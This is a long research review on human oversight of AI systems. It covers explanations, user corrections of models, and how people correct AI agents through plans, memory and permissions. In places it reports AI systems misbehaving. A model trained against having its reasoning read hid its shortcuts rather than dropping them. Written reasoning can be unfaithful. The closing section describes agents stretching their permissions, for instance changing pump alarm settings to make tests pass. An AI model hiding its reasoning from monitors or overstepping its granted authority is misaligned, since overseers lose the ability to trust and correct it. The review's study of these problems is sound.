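Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer. This made no significant difference on any of their three tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about the two-sided arguments in the 2026 study. They then tried an adaptive version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but they still had to find a better answer to benefit from doubting it, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

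Training has had a similar result. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people which kinds of question a language model often got wrong. The teaching helped them anticipate the model's errors but did not improve the accuracy of people and model together.

Giving people something to check the answer against may work better. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Like the controllers' side view, a source lets a person check the answer without relying on the system's argument.

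### A simpler account than the real one

An explanation may describe a different process from the one that produced the decision. One common method, for example, is to fit a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case and show people the simple model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pump's software sets doses using 50 measurements, and that a three-line rule offered as an explanation gives the same dose for 95 patients in 100. A nurse who reads the rule can predict the dose for most of her patients. But the other five are probably unusual in some way, and the software is also more likely to make mistakes with unusual patients. The rule would then be least accurate for the patients whose doses she most needs to check.

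Users often ask for simpler explanations. Zytek and colleagues distinguish between how well an explanation describes the model and how well it describes the world, and the social workers they studied cared mostly about the case in front of them. Some factors the model used puzzled the workers. One couldn't see why missing birth dates for two parents should lower a child's risk. That entry may have described the model correctly. Hiding it would have made the display easier to read, but would also have removed a clue that the model was relying on something odd.

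Language models add another layer of simplification. According to Palod and colleagues, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that popular products often hide the intermediate steps, which leaves most users with no established way to inspect them.

People can't easily tell a record of a system's actual reasoning from a convincing substitute. In the entrance exam study, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing the answers. Yet 83.0 per cent of the time, participants found these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the AI's actual reasoning. A company that chose explanations by user ratings would therefore choose the ones another model wrote afterwards.

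The usual remedy is to test an explanation against the system's behaviour. If a pump's display lists blood pressure and the target as the only influences on the dose, an engineer can change just the patient's recorded age. If the dose changes, the explanation is incomplete. *Sibyl* included a page for similar tests, where social workers could change up to four factors and see the new risk score. They found it helpful in 16.4 per cent of case reviews, compared with 91.8 per cent for the list of factors. They worried that people would mistake its results for advice about how to make a child safer, and thought it would be more useful to supervisors reviewing past decisions, who have more time. Hospitals and manufacturers could likewise test a pump's explanations before nurses depend on them.

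### What the account leaves out

Missing information is harder to notice than false information. Park and colleagues removed an important step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the explanations with contradictions and 66.3 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations, so removing a step raised the rate by only about 24 points. When the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were the most common error.

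A careful reader can notice a gap in an argument, but she is much less likely to catch the problem if the argument is complete and something else drove the decision. A language model's written reasoning is text that it generates, and its answer may depend on things that the text never mentions. Researchers can test for this by including the answer in the question and checking whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) cites earlier studies that found written reasoning can be unfaithful in such conditions, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

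*ReasoningFlow* traced individual errors through models' written reasoning and found that errors in single steps seldom affected the final answer. Sometimes a model abandoned the faulty line of thought, and sometimes it kept the error but still reached the right answer. A mistake partway through the reasoning therefore doesn't prove the answer wrong, and people who reject answers because of such mistakes will often reject correct ones.

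Training can also make written reasoning less informative. When Google penalised a model's written reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts less openly but did not necessarily take fewer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Behavioural tests can reveal a hidden influence, but only if someone thinks to vary it. An engineer who never changes the patient's recorded age won't discover that it affects the dose. Designers can reduce the problem by displaying a decision's inputs as well as the reasons given for it. For example, a pump's log can list every reading and setting the software used. The list won't show which of them mattered, but a nurse can compare each entry with what she sees at the bedside, including those left out of the explanation.

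### Noticing an error that you can't fix

Even people who notice a mistake may do nothing about its cause. Zytek and colleagues expected that social workers might use explanations to correct errors in the model's logic, but saw no evidence of this in 73 case reviews by 13 of the workers. When the workers thought a score was wrong, they tended to ignore it altogether.

The researchers suggest several reasons. The teams normally spent only five to ten minutes on a case, which left no time to review a model. They were already analysing each case thoroughly and treated the score as an extra warning. They also felt uneasy about using a model for such serious decisions. Ignoring a bad score was reasonable in these circumstances, and safer than deferring to it, as some testers without the teams' training did. One who didn't understand a case description wrote that they would "completely defer to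 the model here".

The study combined real descriptions of past cases with artificial data about the families, so it can't show whether the explanations improved the workers' decisions. It also can't show that experts are unwilling to correct a model, because *Sibyl* only let the workers try different values for factors the model already used. A few of them did identify something important that the score didn't account for, such as that a case was a matter for the police, but they had no way to add that fact or to change how the model would score the next similar case.

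## Does letting people correct a system's understanding improve results?

EluciDebug, the email sorter that Kulesza and colleagues built, lets users make the kind of correction that *Sibyl* did not allow. It is also simple enough that a reader can follow a correction from the user's mouse input to the program's decision.

### What one correction does

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each folder, the program starts with that folder's share of the messages it has learned from. It multiplies this share by the folder's probability for each listed word that appears in the new message, then picks the folder with the larger result.

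Suppose the program uses ten words, which have appeared 100 times between them in hockey messages, and "playoff" accounts for three of those appearances. The program adds one virtual appearance for each word, so the probability of "playoff" in the hockey folder is

(1 + 3) / (10 + 100) = 4/110 = 0.036.

If the baseball folder has the same counts, the word doesn't help to tell the two sports apart. But the user knows that only the hockey playoffs are on at the moment, so she drags the word's hockey bar upwards. This raises its virtual appearances from 1 to 8 and the total from 10 to 17:

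(8 + 3) / (17 + 100) = 11/117 = 0.094.

The word is now 2.6 times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message. If the folders are the same size and a message contains no other listed word, its probability of being about hockey rises from 50 to 72 per cent. Because the total has grown, each of the other nine words becomes about 6 per cent less likely in the hockey folder. Some messages that never mention playoffs therefore shift slightly towards baseball.

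She could have achieved the same result by labelling examples, but it would have taken longer. If every new hockey message contained "playoff" once among five listed words, she would have to label 12 of them, since (4 + 12) / (110 + 60) is also 0.094. Those labels would also strengthen the other listed words in the messages.

### Half an hour with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program started with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version, and the other 37 used a version with no explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

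The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts messages in the wrong folder or misses messages that belong in the right one. The full version's users reached an average of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the people who only labelled messages. Each of their actions also improved the score about twice as much. They removed seven of the ten words the program had chosen and added about 35 others. They labelled 47 messages on average, while the other group labelled 182.

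They also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how such a program makes decisions (15.8 points out of 24, against 10.4). Most of the difference came from words that influenced the program without having any obvious link to the topic. However, only this group had a display of important words to use during the test, so some of its advantage may have come from reading the display rather than from a better mental model. Few people in either group realised that the size of each folder also affected the predictions, although the full version displayed it.

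The accuracy result is also limited because the labelling group's program could use only ten words at a time, which it selected automatically. When the researchers later retrained everyone's programs with all the words in the labelled messages, the labelling group reached 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. This second comparison left out the word edits, so it mainly reflects the labelling group's larger number of labels, 182 against 47. But the labelling group had only sorted messages, and its 0.94 was still higher than anything people achieved by editing words.

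If users are willing to label 200 examples, a designer should probably let them and use every word in those examples. Editing is more useful when examples are scarce, as they are for a new folder or a rare fault. A hospital, for instance, should not have to collect 182 examples of a pump misreading a patient's pressure before correcting it.

### Explanations without a way to respond

The EluciDebug group had both explanations and word controls, so the experiment can't show which helped. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues separated the two in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, again using emails about hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct the program's label, and a third could name three words the program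 should treat as important.

In the first experiment, the model was right only about 76 per cent of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated with it and being able to give feedback made them less so, which meant people were most frustrated when they saw an explanation but couldn't give feedback. The two effects seem simply to have added up, because there was no significant evidence that explanations were more frustrating when people couldn't respond to them. People mostly disliked the model's poor quality, which the explanations exposed. Of those who saw explanations, 81 per cent described the model as not good enough, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't.

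In the second experiment, the model was right about 94 per cent of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. However, people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback.

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied people's feedback only after the session, so these ratings measure how people felt about being able to correct the program, not whether their corrections worked.

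| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After people corrected labels on 20 emails | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After people named important words in 20 emails | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Naming words was more useful than correcting labels with both models. It removed about 41 per cent of the weaker model's errors and 25 per cent of the better model's, so the same amount of work achieved less when the model was already good.

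Seeing an explanation made almost no difference to how much people's corrections helped (less than 0.2 percentage points). This counts against the idea that people must see a system's reasoning before they can correct it. But most people already know which words relate to hockey, so they may not have needed the explanation. A nurse may need one, because nurses can't guess which reading or target a pump is using.

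Many participants also expected the program to improve by itself. Among those who could not give feedback on the weaker model, 53 per cent predicted that it would correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong. People who believe this have little reason to correct a system, or to keep checking for a mistake they have already seen.

### Editing the rules

In *Editable XAI* (explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people rewrite a model's rules instead of adjusting one word at a time. Their system, CoExplain, makes predictions with a neural network but shows people a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. CoExplain fits the tree to the network's answers, not the true answers. The tree is simpler than the network, but the two agreed about 97 per cent of the time in the study.

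When someone edits the tree, CoExplain builds a new network that follows the edited rules. Suppose a nurse writes a rule to call the doctor if the dose is at least 15 units and the pressure is below 65. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one that switches on if the answer is yes and one that switches on if it is no. The next layer combines the two tests using

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1),

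where *p* and *q* are the outputs of the "yes" neurons. If both are 1, the result is 1, and if either is 0, the result is 0. The last layer adds up all the branches that lead to the same answer and caps the total at 1, so any one of them is enough.

CoExplain then replaces the abrupt switches with smooth curves, so a dose just above 15 might give an output of 0.6 instead of 1. This lets ordinary training move the thresholds a little at a time. The user can have CoExplain adjust only the thresholds, for example from 15 units to 14, or rearrange the tree as well. If it rearranges the tree, training also uses spare neurons that have no effect at first but can become new tests. CoExplain draws the improved tree next to the user's own, and she can accept all of it or only the parts she agrees with.

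Chen and colleagues first watched 14 people write rules without this help. The participants had guideline rules that were more accurate than their own, but most preferred rules that made sense to them. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". They struggled to choose thresholds, and were often dissatisfied with their rules' accuracy even after repeated editing.

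In the main study, 43 participants predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five facts about each case. To create a disagreement, the researchers trained the AI on one part of the data and gave participants guideline rules based on another part, where different patterns held. One group could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could edit them with CoExplain's help.

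| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the AI's rules into the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Edits per task | None | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time per task | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

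Whether editing helped depends on which data resemble the cases the AI will be used on. If a hospital's patients differ from those the AI was trained on, and its staff know how they differ, the second row suggests that their edits could make a poor model useful. The gaps in that row are large, but the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. If the patients don't differ, editing by hand lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, and editing with CoExplain lowers it by nine.

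People who could edit the AI's rules were also much better at predicting its decisions. Before they looked at the rules again, they were right 81 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for people who could only read them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, as Onnasch and colleagues did for people who still chose actions themselves. But the two groups were predicting different AIs, and someone who has written the rules will find the AI easy to predict even if she has learned nothing about the original model.

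CoExplain's help could have made people too deferential. Participants accepted about 90 per cent of the changes it suggested, which may mean the suggestions were good or that people didn't examine them closely. One pharmacy student accepted a heart-rate threshold because she didn't know the usual numbers, which seems sensible. Another participant kept trying to include age in his house-price rules, but CoExplain left it out each time, and he wondered whether to just follow the AI.

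The trees were small, with at most four levels of tests, and the participants were young people from a university. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting a large model into parts that people could edit separately, but they haven't tested this.

### Correcting a concept

EluciDebug and CoExplain both work with facts that people can name, such as a word or a patient's age. A model receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, and nobody can correct the model by editing pixels. Some researchers therefore build concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether each of a list of named concepts is present, then use those estimates to reach an answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly detects dots in a picture of unmarked skin. The user changes the value for "dots" from 1 to 0, and the model recalculates its prediction.

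Researchers usually test whether corrections help by simulating the user, replacing the model's estimates with the correct values. The gains can be large. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the simulated user corrected more groups of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that works from a written caption of each picture. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the kinds of picture the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the list of concepts for the correct answer, so the simulated user already knew the answer.

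Even accurate corrections can turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections based on the concept labels supplied with each picture raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. The published rates imply that, for every 1,000 photographs, the corrections fixed about 143 wrong answers and spoiled about 76 right ones. On ImageNet, a much broader collection of pictures, the corrections fixed 75 answers per 1,000 and spoiled 22.

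Real people do worse at correcting models than simulated users do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants typically corrected two or three concepts per case, and the model's accuracy generally did not improve. It fell when experts made the corrections and when members of the public corrected an accurate model, but it rose or stayed the same when members of the public corrected an inaccurate one.

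The researchers concluded that the models' concepts mostly didn't match the ones people were trying to adjust. A concept's name doesn't guarantee that the model uses it as a person would. If the value for "striped wing" partly reflects the colour of the background, someone who corrects it will change more than they intended. Their study is the most direct evidence on whether people can improve such models, and a good reason not to rely on simulated corrections alone.

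Choosing carefully which concepts people check may help. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method that picks the few concepts most likely to matter for each case. The method made corrections much more effective on bird photographs, but on collections of text, a simpler way of ranking the concepts did worse than choosing them at random. A hospital that asks its nurses to check three of a pump's 50 inputs therefore needs evidence that those three are the most useful to check.

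### A thermostat that learned too much

In all these studies, people knew when they were correcting the system, but many products learn from what people do without asking what they mean by it. Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that built a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments, for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*. People in ten of the 19 households also kept diaries for three weeks.

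One man turned down his Nest thermostat while his pregnant daughter was visiting, because she disliked the heat, and the device added the change to its daily schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions", he complained, and six months after praising the Nest he was thinking of removing it. The same dial changed tonight's temperature and taught the device what its owners usually wanted, so an override could create an error, whereas overriding an ordinary pump only leaves an existing error in place.

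The owners could edit the schedule directly, and several did, but some suspected that their corrections had backfired. One deleted all the temporary changes that the Nest had stored, after which it seemed to stop learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault. Another repeatedly corrected the thermostat when it switched to its energy-saving "away" setting while he was at home. Later it stopped switching even when the house was empty. He first blamed his corrections, then the thermostat's position on the wall.

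Others adapted to the Nest. One man erased the schedule and started again, limiting himself to three adjustments a day so that the thermostat would have less to memorise. The researchers list nine people for whom it remembered settings well enough, many with regular routines, and eight for whom the learning did not work well. Most participants were affluent men with technical jobs, so other owners might have had more difficulty.

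Yang and Newman propose letting people mark a change as an exception, so that the system makes the adjustment but doesn't learn from it. This would take one button. They admit that people don't always know at the time whether a change is exceptional, and that it isn't clear when a system should ask them to review past changes. An AI assistant that saves notes about its user faces the same choice between following a request once and learning from it.

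### An office with visible rules

Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005) had already built a system with some of the controls that the Nest lacked, described in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*. It ran in offices at Lancaster University, where sensors recorded temperature, noise, light, humidity and whether the window was open. The system learned rules such as "if the temperature is hot, turn on the fan" from these records and from the times when a person used her fan or heater.

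When the system suggested turning on the fan, users could see the rule behind the suggestion and stop the system from using that rule again. They could also add their own rules, change the temperature at which "mild" became "hot", and choose whether the system controlled each device by itself or asked first. One of the researchers let it turn on the heater by itself but not the fan, because the fan might blow her papers around, while a colleague wanted the opposite.

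The study can't show whether these controls improved anything, because only four of the developers used the system, for about a month, and nobody measured its performance. Its questionnaire of 30 people, 26 of whom had never used the system, is better evidence of what people want than of what they would do. More than 90 per cent wanted to be able to control such a system, and only 17 per cent liked the idea of starting it and forgetting about it. Only 10 per cent found the system's table of rules clear, compared with 69 per cent for rules written as ordinary sentences.

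The system's early versions give better evidence of how much effort users will accept. They required users to tick a box whenever they turned the fan on or off. Even people with a stake in the project found this too much trouble, so the developers built a sensor to detect the fan's electric current instead.

### The work of correcting

Correcting a system is one of the tasks automation leaves behind, and it takes time that the automation was meant to save. Chen and colleagues assume that labelling an example takes 6.6 seconds. At that speed, someone could sort about 270 messages by hand in the 30 minutes that participants spent improving EluciDebug. Correcting the program is a good use of half an hour for someone who receives 1,000 messages a week, but someone who receives 20 a month would need more than a year to save the half hour she spent, and she would still have to find the messages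 the program had misfiled.

Editing can still be faster than labeling cases. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone would need to label 148 heart disease cases, taking about 16 minutes, to match what people achieved with CoExplain in 3.4 minutes. They simulated the labels using the guideline rules, so real people, who make mistakes, might need to label more cases.

People also become less willing to do this work over time. Most of the Nest's owners paid less attention to the schedule once they had settled in. The energy savings that people did report came largely from checking the device's records and changing the settings themselves, so the benefit depended on work that they gradually stopped doing. One member of a group may also do the work while others undo it. One owner set his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature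 too high or too low.

Users can also make a system worse, as people did with the accurate concept models. An undo button limits the damage if users notice it. EluciDebug's users can notice within seconds because the system marks the predictions that have changed. Undo would have been less useful to the man whose Nest stopped learning. He could have restored the deleted settings to find out whether deleting them had caused the problem, but the Nest took about a week to build a schedule, so he would have waited days for the answer.

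Constraints can prevent some of the damage in advance. CoExplain's users can lock a threshold that they are sure about, and two sliders control how far its suggestions may depart from their rules. One slider covers the tree's predictions and the other its structure. Training then looks for the lowest total of

error on the data + *a* × difference in predictions + *b* × difference in structure,

where the sliders set *a* and *b*. High values protect what the user knows, but they also protect her mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that freezing whole rules could be too restrictive and lower accuracy, so CoExplain makes changes to protected rules costly instead of forbidding them. The bird photograph study similarly found that a mild adjustment to each concept gave the best balance between fixing wrong answers and preserving right ones.

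Another safeguard is to test a correction on past cases before adopting it. CoExplain displays the accuracy of the user's rules on its training data, which would expose a careless edit. But the test becomes less reliable the more new cases differ from old ones. If a doctor changes a rule because her patients differ from those in the records, the new rule will score worse on the records even when it is right for her patients.

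## What is left to people when AI agents do the work, and how can they correct an agent?

The programs people corrected in those experiments each made one kind of decision, such as which folder an email belongs in. An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human input between them. Suppose a hospital has a coding agent add a screen to its pump software to show the last 24 hours of doses. The agent reads the existing code, writes the new code, tests it and submits the change. A hospital programmer still has to state what the screen is for, decide which files and systems the agent may access, and answer its questions, such as whether to include doses that nurses gave by hand. Then she reviews the result and repairs it or sends it back.

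In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) found in studies of programmers, writers and designers that people using generative AI spent less time producing work and more time evaluating it, much the same pattern Bainbridge had found in process plants. In one experiment they cite, programmers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some struggled to find bugs because they hadn't written the code and didn't know where to look.

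Stating the goal also took work. Some programmers wrote detailed comments just to steer Copilot and deleted them afterwards. Manufacturing designers had to specify their requirements in advance, although they normally worked them out step by step.

Most of these studies used early tools that suggested a few lines or paragraphs at a time. The finding that AI makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder probably holds less well now, but people's work has shifted further towards evaluation as agents write whole programs. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people should concentrate on specifying, verifying and overseeing work. They add that this shift appears in experiments but barely yet in labour-market data.

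### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Colleagues there normally review each change before it joins the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. The paper's main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent, though developers chose for themselves when to start and how much to use it.

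| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment as before. The percentages in the table, combined with the growth in volume, imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

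Even so, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers also didn't follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes in the next two weeks. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Somebody has to notice a defect before reverting it, so the share of changes that people revert is

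*d* × *q*,

where *d* is the share of changes with a serious defect and *q* is the share of those defects that somebody notices and reverses. Suppose, with invented figures, that *d* doubles from 2 to 4 per cent while *q* halves from 50 to 25 per cent. The revert rate stays at 1 per cent although twice as many changes are defective. When fewer people read the code, *q* may well fall.

Other explanations are more reassuring. Human reviewers may have caught few serious defects, or AI reviewers may now catch the same ones. The company could find out by randomly assigning some AI-written changes to careful human review and comparing how many defects later turn up in those changes and in the rest. Revert counts also can't measure whether the code will be hard to modify, or whether the staff still understand it well enough to repair it. Human review used to help them understand it, because they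 learned about the program by reading each other's changes.

Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public and AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed changes less often when AI use was traceable, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46 per cent for changes that apparently didn't. Reviewers may therefore also be giving less attention to code their colleagues write without AI.

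### The plan

If people can't read everything an agent produces, they might do better to correct what it works from. A plan is the easiest place to start. The hospital programmer could see from a few lines of the plan that the agent will leave out manual doses, and correct that before it writes any code.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. A language model wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers randomly varied whether people could edit the plan, correct individual actions, do both or neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

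| | Agent alone | Person corrects actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Good plan, mostly carried out well | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Good plan, mostly carried out badly | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The flawed plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent then made only one of them. A few people fixed this by editing the plan. In the third row, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only while it was acting. Edits changed what the agent did next, but people also edited plans that needed no changes, which made failure more common on the task in the second row. Taking part in planning made the work more demanding and frustrating, and didn't help people judge which plans to trust.

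As agents write better plans, a larger share of people's edits will change plans that were already right. For the same reason, most of a nurse's corrections can be wrong when false readings are rare. A designer could reduce the damage from mistaken edits by having the agent explain what an edit would change before adopting it.

Most people might not edit an agent's plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a planning mode for a spreadsheet agent at Microsoft. The agent asked questions, then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user could rewrite, reorder or carry out in part. Twenty-four people each did one task, such as making a budget or choosing a film, with the planning mode and a similar task without it. Only two edited the plan directly, and only ten changed the first plan in any way.

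However, people answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44 per cent of the requirements they expressed came from those answers. With the planning mode, 14 per cent of their requirements emerged only after they had seen the agent's work, compared with 41 per cent without it. The finished spreadsheets were similar, and planning took slightly longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), but people preferred it. Answering a question is probably easier than spotting a wrong assumption in a sensible-looking plan. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on the act-or-ask calculation. There is less reason to ask about a budget category than about a dose, because a mistake would do far less harm.

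A shared plan can also show who does what. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document where a scientist and an agent can both see the tasks, roles and progress, and work through the steps together.

People can also use a plan to repair a run that has gone wrong. *Plover* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs through their screens. The user can type a correction, mark the right button on a screenshot or edit the steps still to come. The planner then proposes a change to the remaining steps and leaves the completed ones alone. The researchers reran 38 tasks that an agent had previously failed, and 12 succeeded without help. On the other 26, one of the researchers stepped in about twice per task, usually for less than half a minute each time. Of these, 17 succeeded completely and six in part.

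This shows that many failures are small enough to repair, but not that ordinary users would find them. Some of the 26 might have succeeded on another try without help, as the 12 did. If a Plover user takes the mouse and does a step herself, the plan doesn't record it. She has overridden the agent without correcting its understanding, so it may base its next steps on a false account of what has happened.

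### The memory

A plan lasts for one job, but many agents also store notes for later jobs. Suppose the programmer tells her agent that the staff on one ward want doses in micrograms per minute. If the agent stores this as a general preference, it may use the same units for a ward that uses millilitres per hour.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers for *MemoSync*. Many kept files of standing instructions for their agents, but 11 rarely read these in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. In MemoSync, the agent proposes each new memory, and the developer approves or edits it and limits it to one session, one project or her own use. Before each piece of work, she can see which memories the agent has selected and remove any that don't apply, and afterwards she can check the result against the remaining memories. Limiting a memory to one session serves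 the same purpose as the exception button that Yang and Newman proposed for the Nest thermostat.

The researchers compared MemoSync with automatic memory and with a text file that developers maintained themselves. Each of 132 participants used one of the three to build two software projects, with two sessions on each. The MemoSync group did significantly better work and, on average, had the closest match between what they expected the agent to remember and what it did remember. They spent more effort checking and correcting its memory but didn't report a heavier workload. An exploratory analysis suggests that the closer match came mainly from knowing more accurately what the agent had stored. Nine developers also used MemoSync for a week on their own projects.

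This is fairly good evidence that corrections carry over to later work, because each project continued in a second session. But the experiment tested the system as a whole, so it can't show how often the agent followed a particular edit. A memory is usually text given to the model, and the model may not follow it.

Deleting a memory can be harder than editing one. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that a system may already have turned the memory's content into a reusable skill or trained it into the model. If the programmer's agent has written a script that converts every dose to micrograms, deleting the note about units does not change the script.

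### The picture of the user

An agent may also act on things the user never told it about herself. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display of a chatbot's apparent guesses about a person's age, gender, education and social class. They used Llama 2, an older open model whose internal activity they could read as lists of numbers. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each trait from Llama 2's internal activity. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations they hadn't been trained on.

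The user can change a guess by pinning it, for example setting "college education" to 100 per cent. The program then changes the model's internal numbers *x* to

*x* + *N* × *v*,

where *v* is a direction associated with the trait and *N* sets how far to move along it. The chatbot answers again, and the change stays in force until the user removes the pin. The researchers tested 30 questions for each trait and made the model answer as if for two contrasting users. Another model could tell which answer was meant for which user 93 to 100 per cent of the time. In one case, setting the user's social class to low made the chatbot claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

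The edit clearly changes the answers, but the display may not show what produced the original ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a baseline fitted to the wording of the conversations recognises the traits about as well as the probes do. The published accuracy therefore leaves open whether the model has an internal representation of its user. The dashboard also uses one set of probes to read a trait and another to change it, because the second set steers the model better. A user who moves a bar may therefore change something other than what the bar measures.

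Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, tried the dashboard. They valued seeing the guesses, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control, though feeling in control doesn't mean they got better answers.

Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, tried to infer a person's long-term goals, a much harder task. Their system, Tempo, took screenshots of 14 people's computers for a week. A language model grouped what they showed into small operations, then purposeful actions, recurring activities and finally life goals. When one of the researchers used it, Tempo interpreted routine messages about paperwork as an effort to become better known in the field. The researcher removed that activity, and Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the goals it had inferred.

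People gave 80 per cent of the goals a positive score for accuracy. At the end of the week, they edited goals in two views, one showing the chain of activities and actions behind each goal and the other showing only the screenshots. The chain gave 93 per cent of people enough insight into how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43 per cent for the screenshots. Differences between the goals may explain part of this gap, because each view showed a different set.

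Tempo keeps each edit as a constraint, and its software blocks any later update that would rename, merge or delete an edited entry. But people edited their goals only once, after the week was over, so the study can't show whether their edits improved later inferences. The study also reveals a weakness in the argument for letting users correct a system, which depends on users often having the information the system lacks. Some people accepted flattering goals without looking at the evidence. Another participant could tell that a goal was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to suggest alternatives.

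### The permissions

An agent's accounts and tools determine what it can do, but what it is permitted to do depends on instructions it has to interpret. The programmer's agent might have a password for the settings of working pumps and an instruction to "make the tests pass". If a test fails because of an alarm setting, the agent may take the instruction as permission to change the setting.

In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as giving them wider authority than anyone intended.

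If the agent had stated that interpretation beforehand, it could have prevented some harm. When an agent displays "I may change alarm settings to make the tests pass", the programmer can forbid this for the rest of the run instead of refusing a single action. This works only if the agent has already misread its instructions when it makes the statement, the statement is specific, and somebody reads it in time. A statement such as "I may fix anything that blocks the tests" sounds harmless but covers almost everything. An agent may also start to stretch its authority only hours later, when it meets an obstacle. And if its written account doesn't match what drives its actions, the programmer can approve the statement and still get the wrong behaviour.

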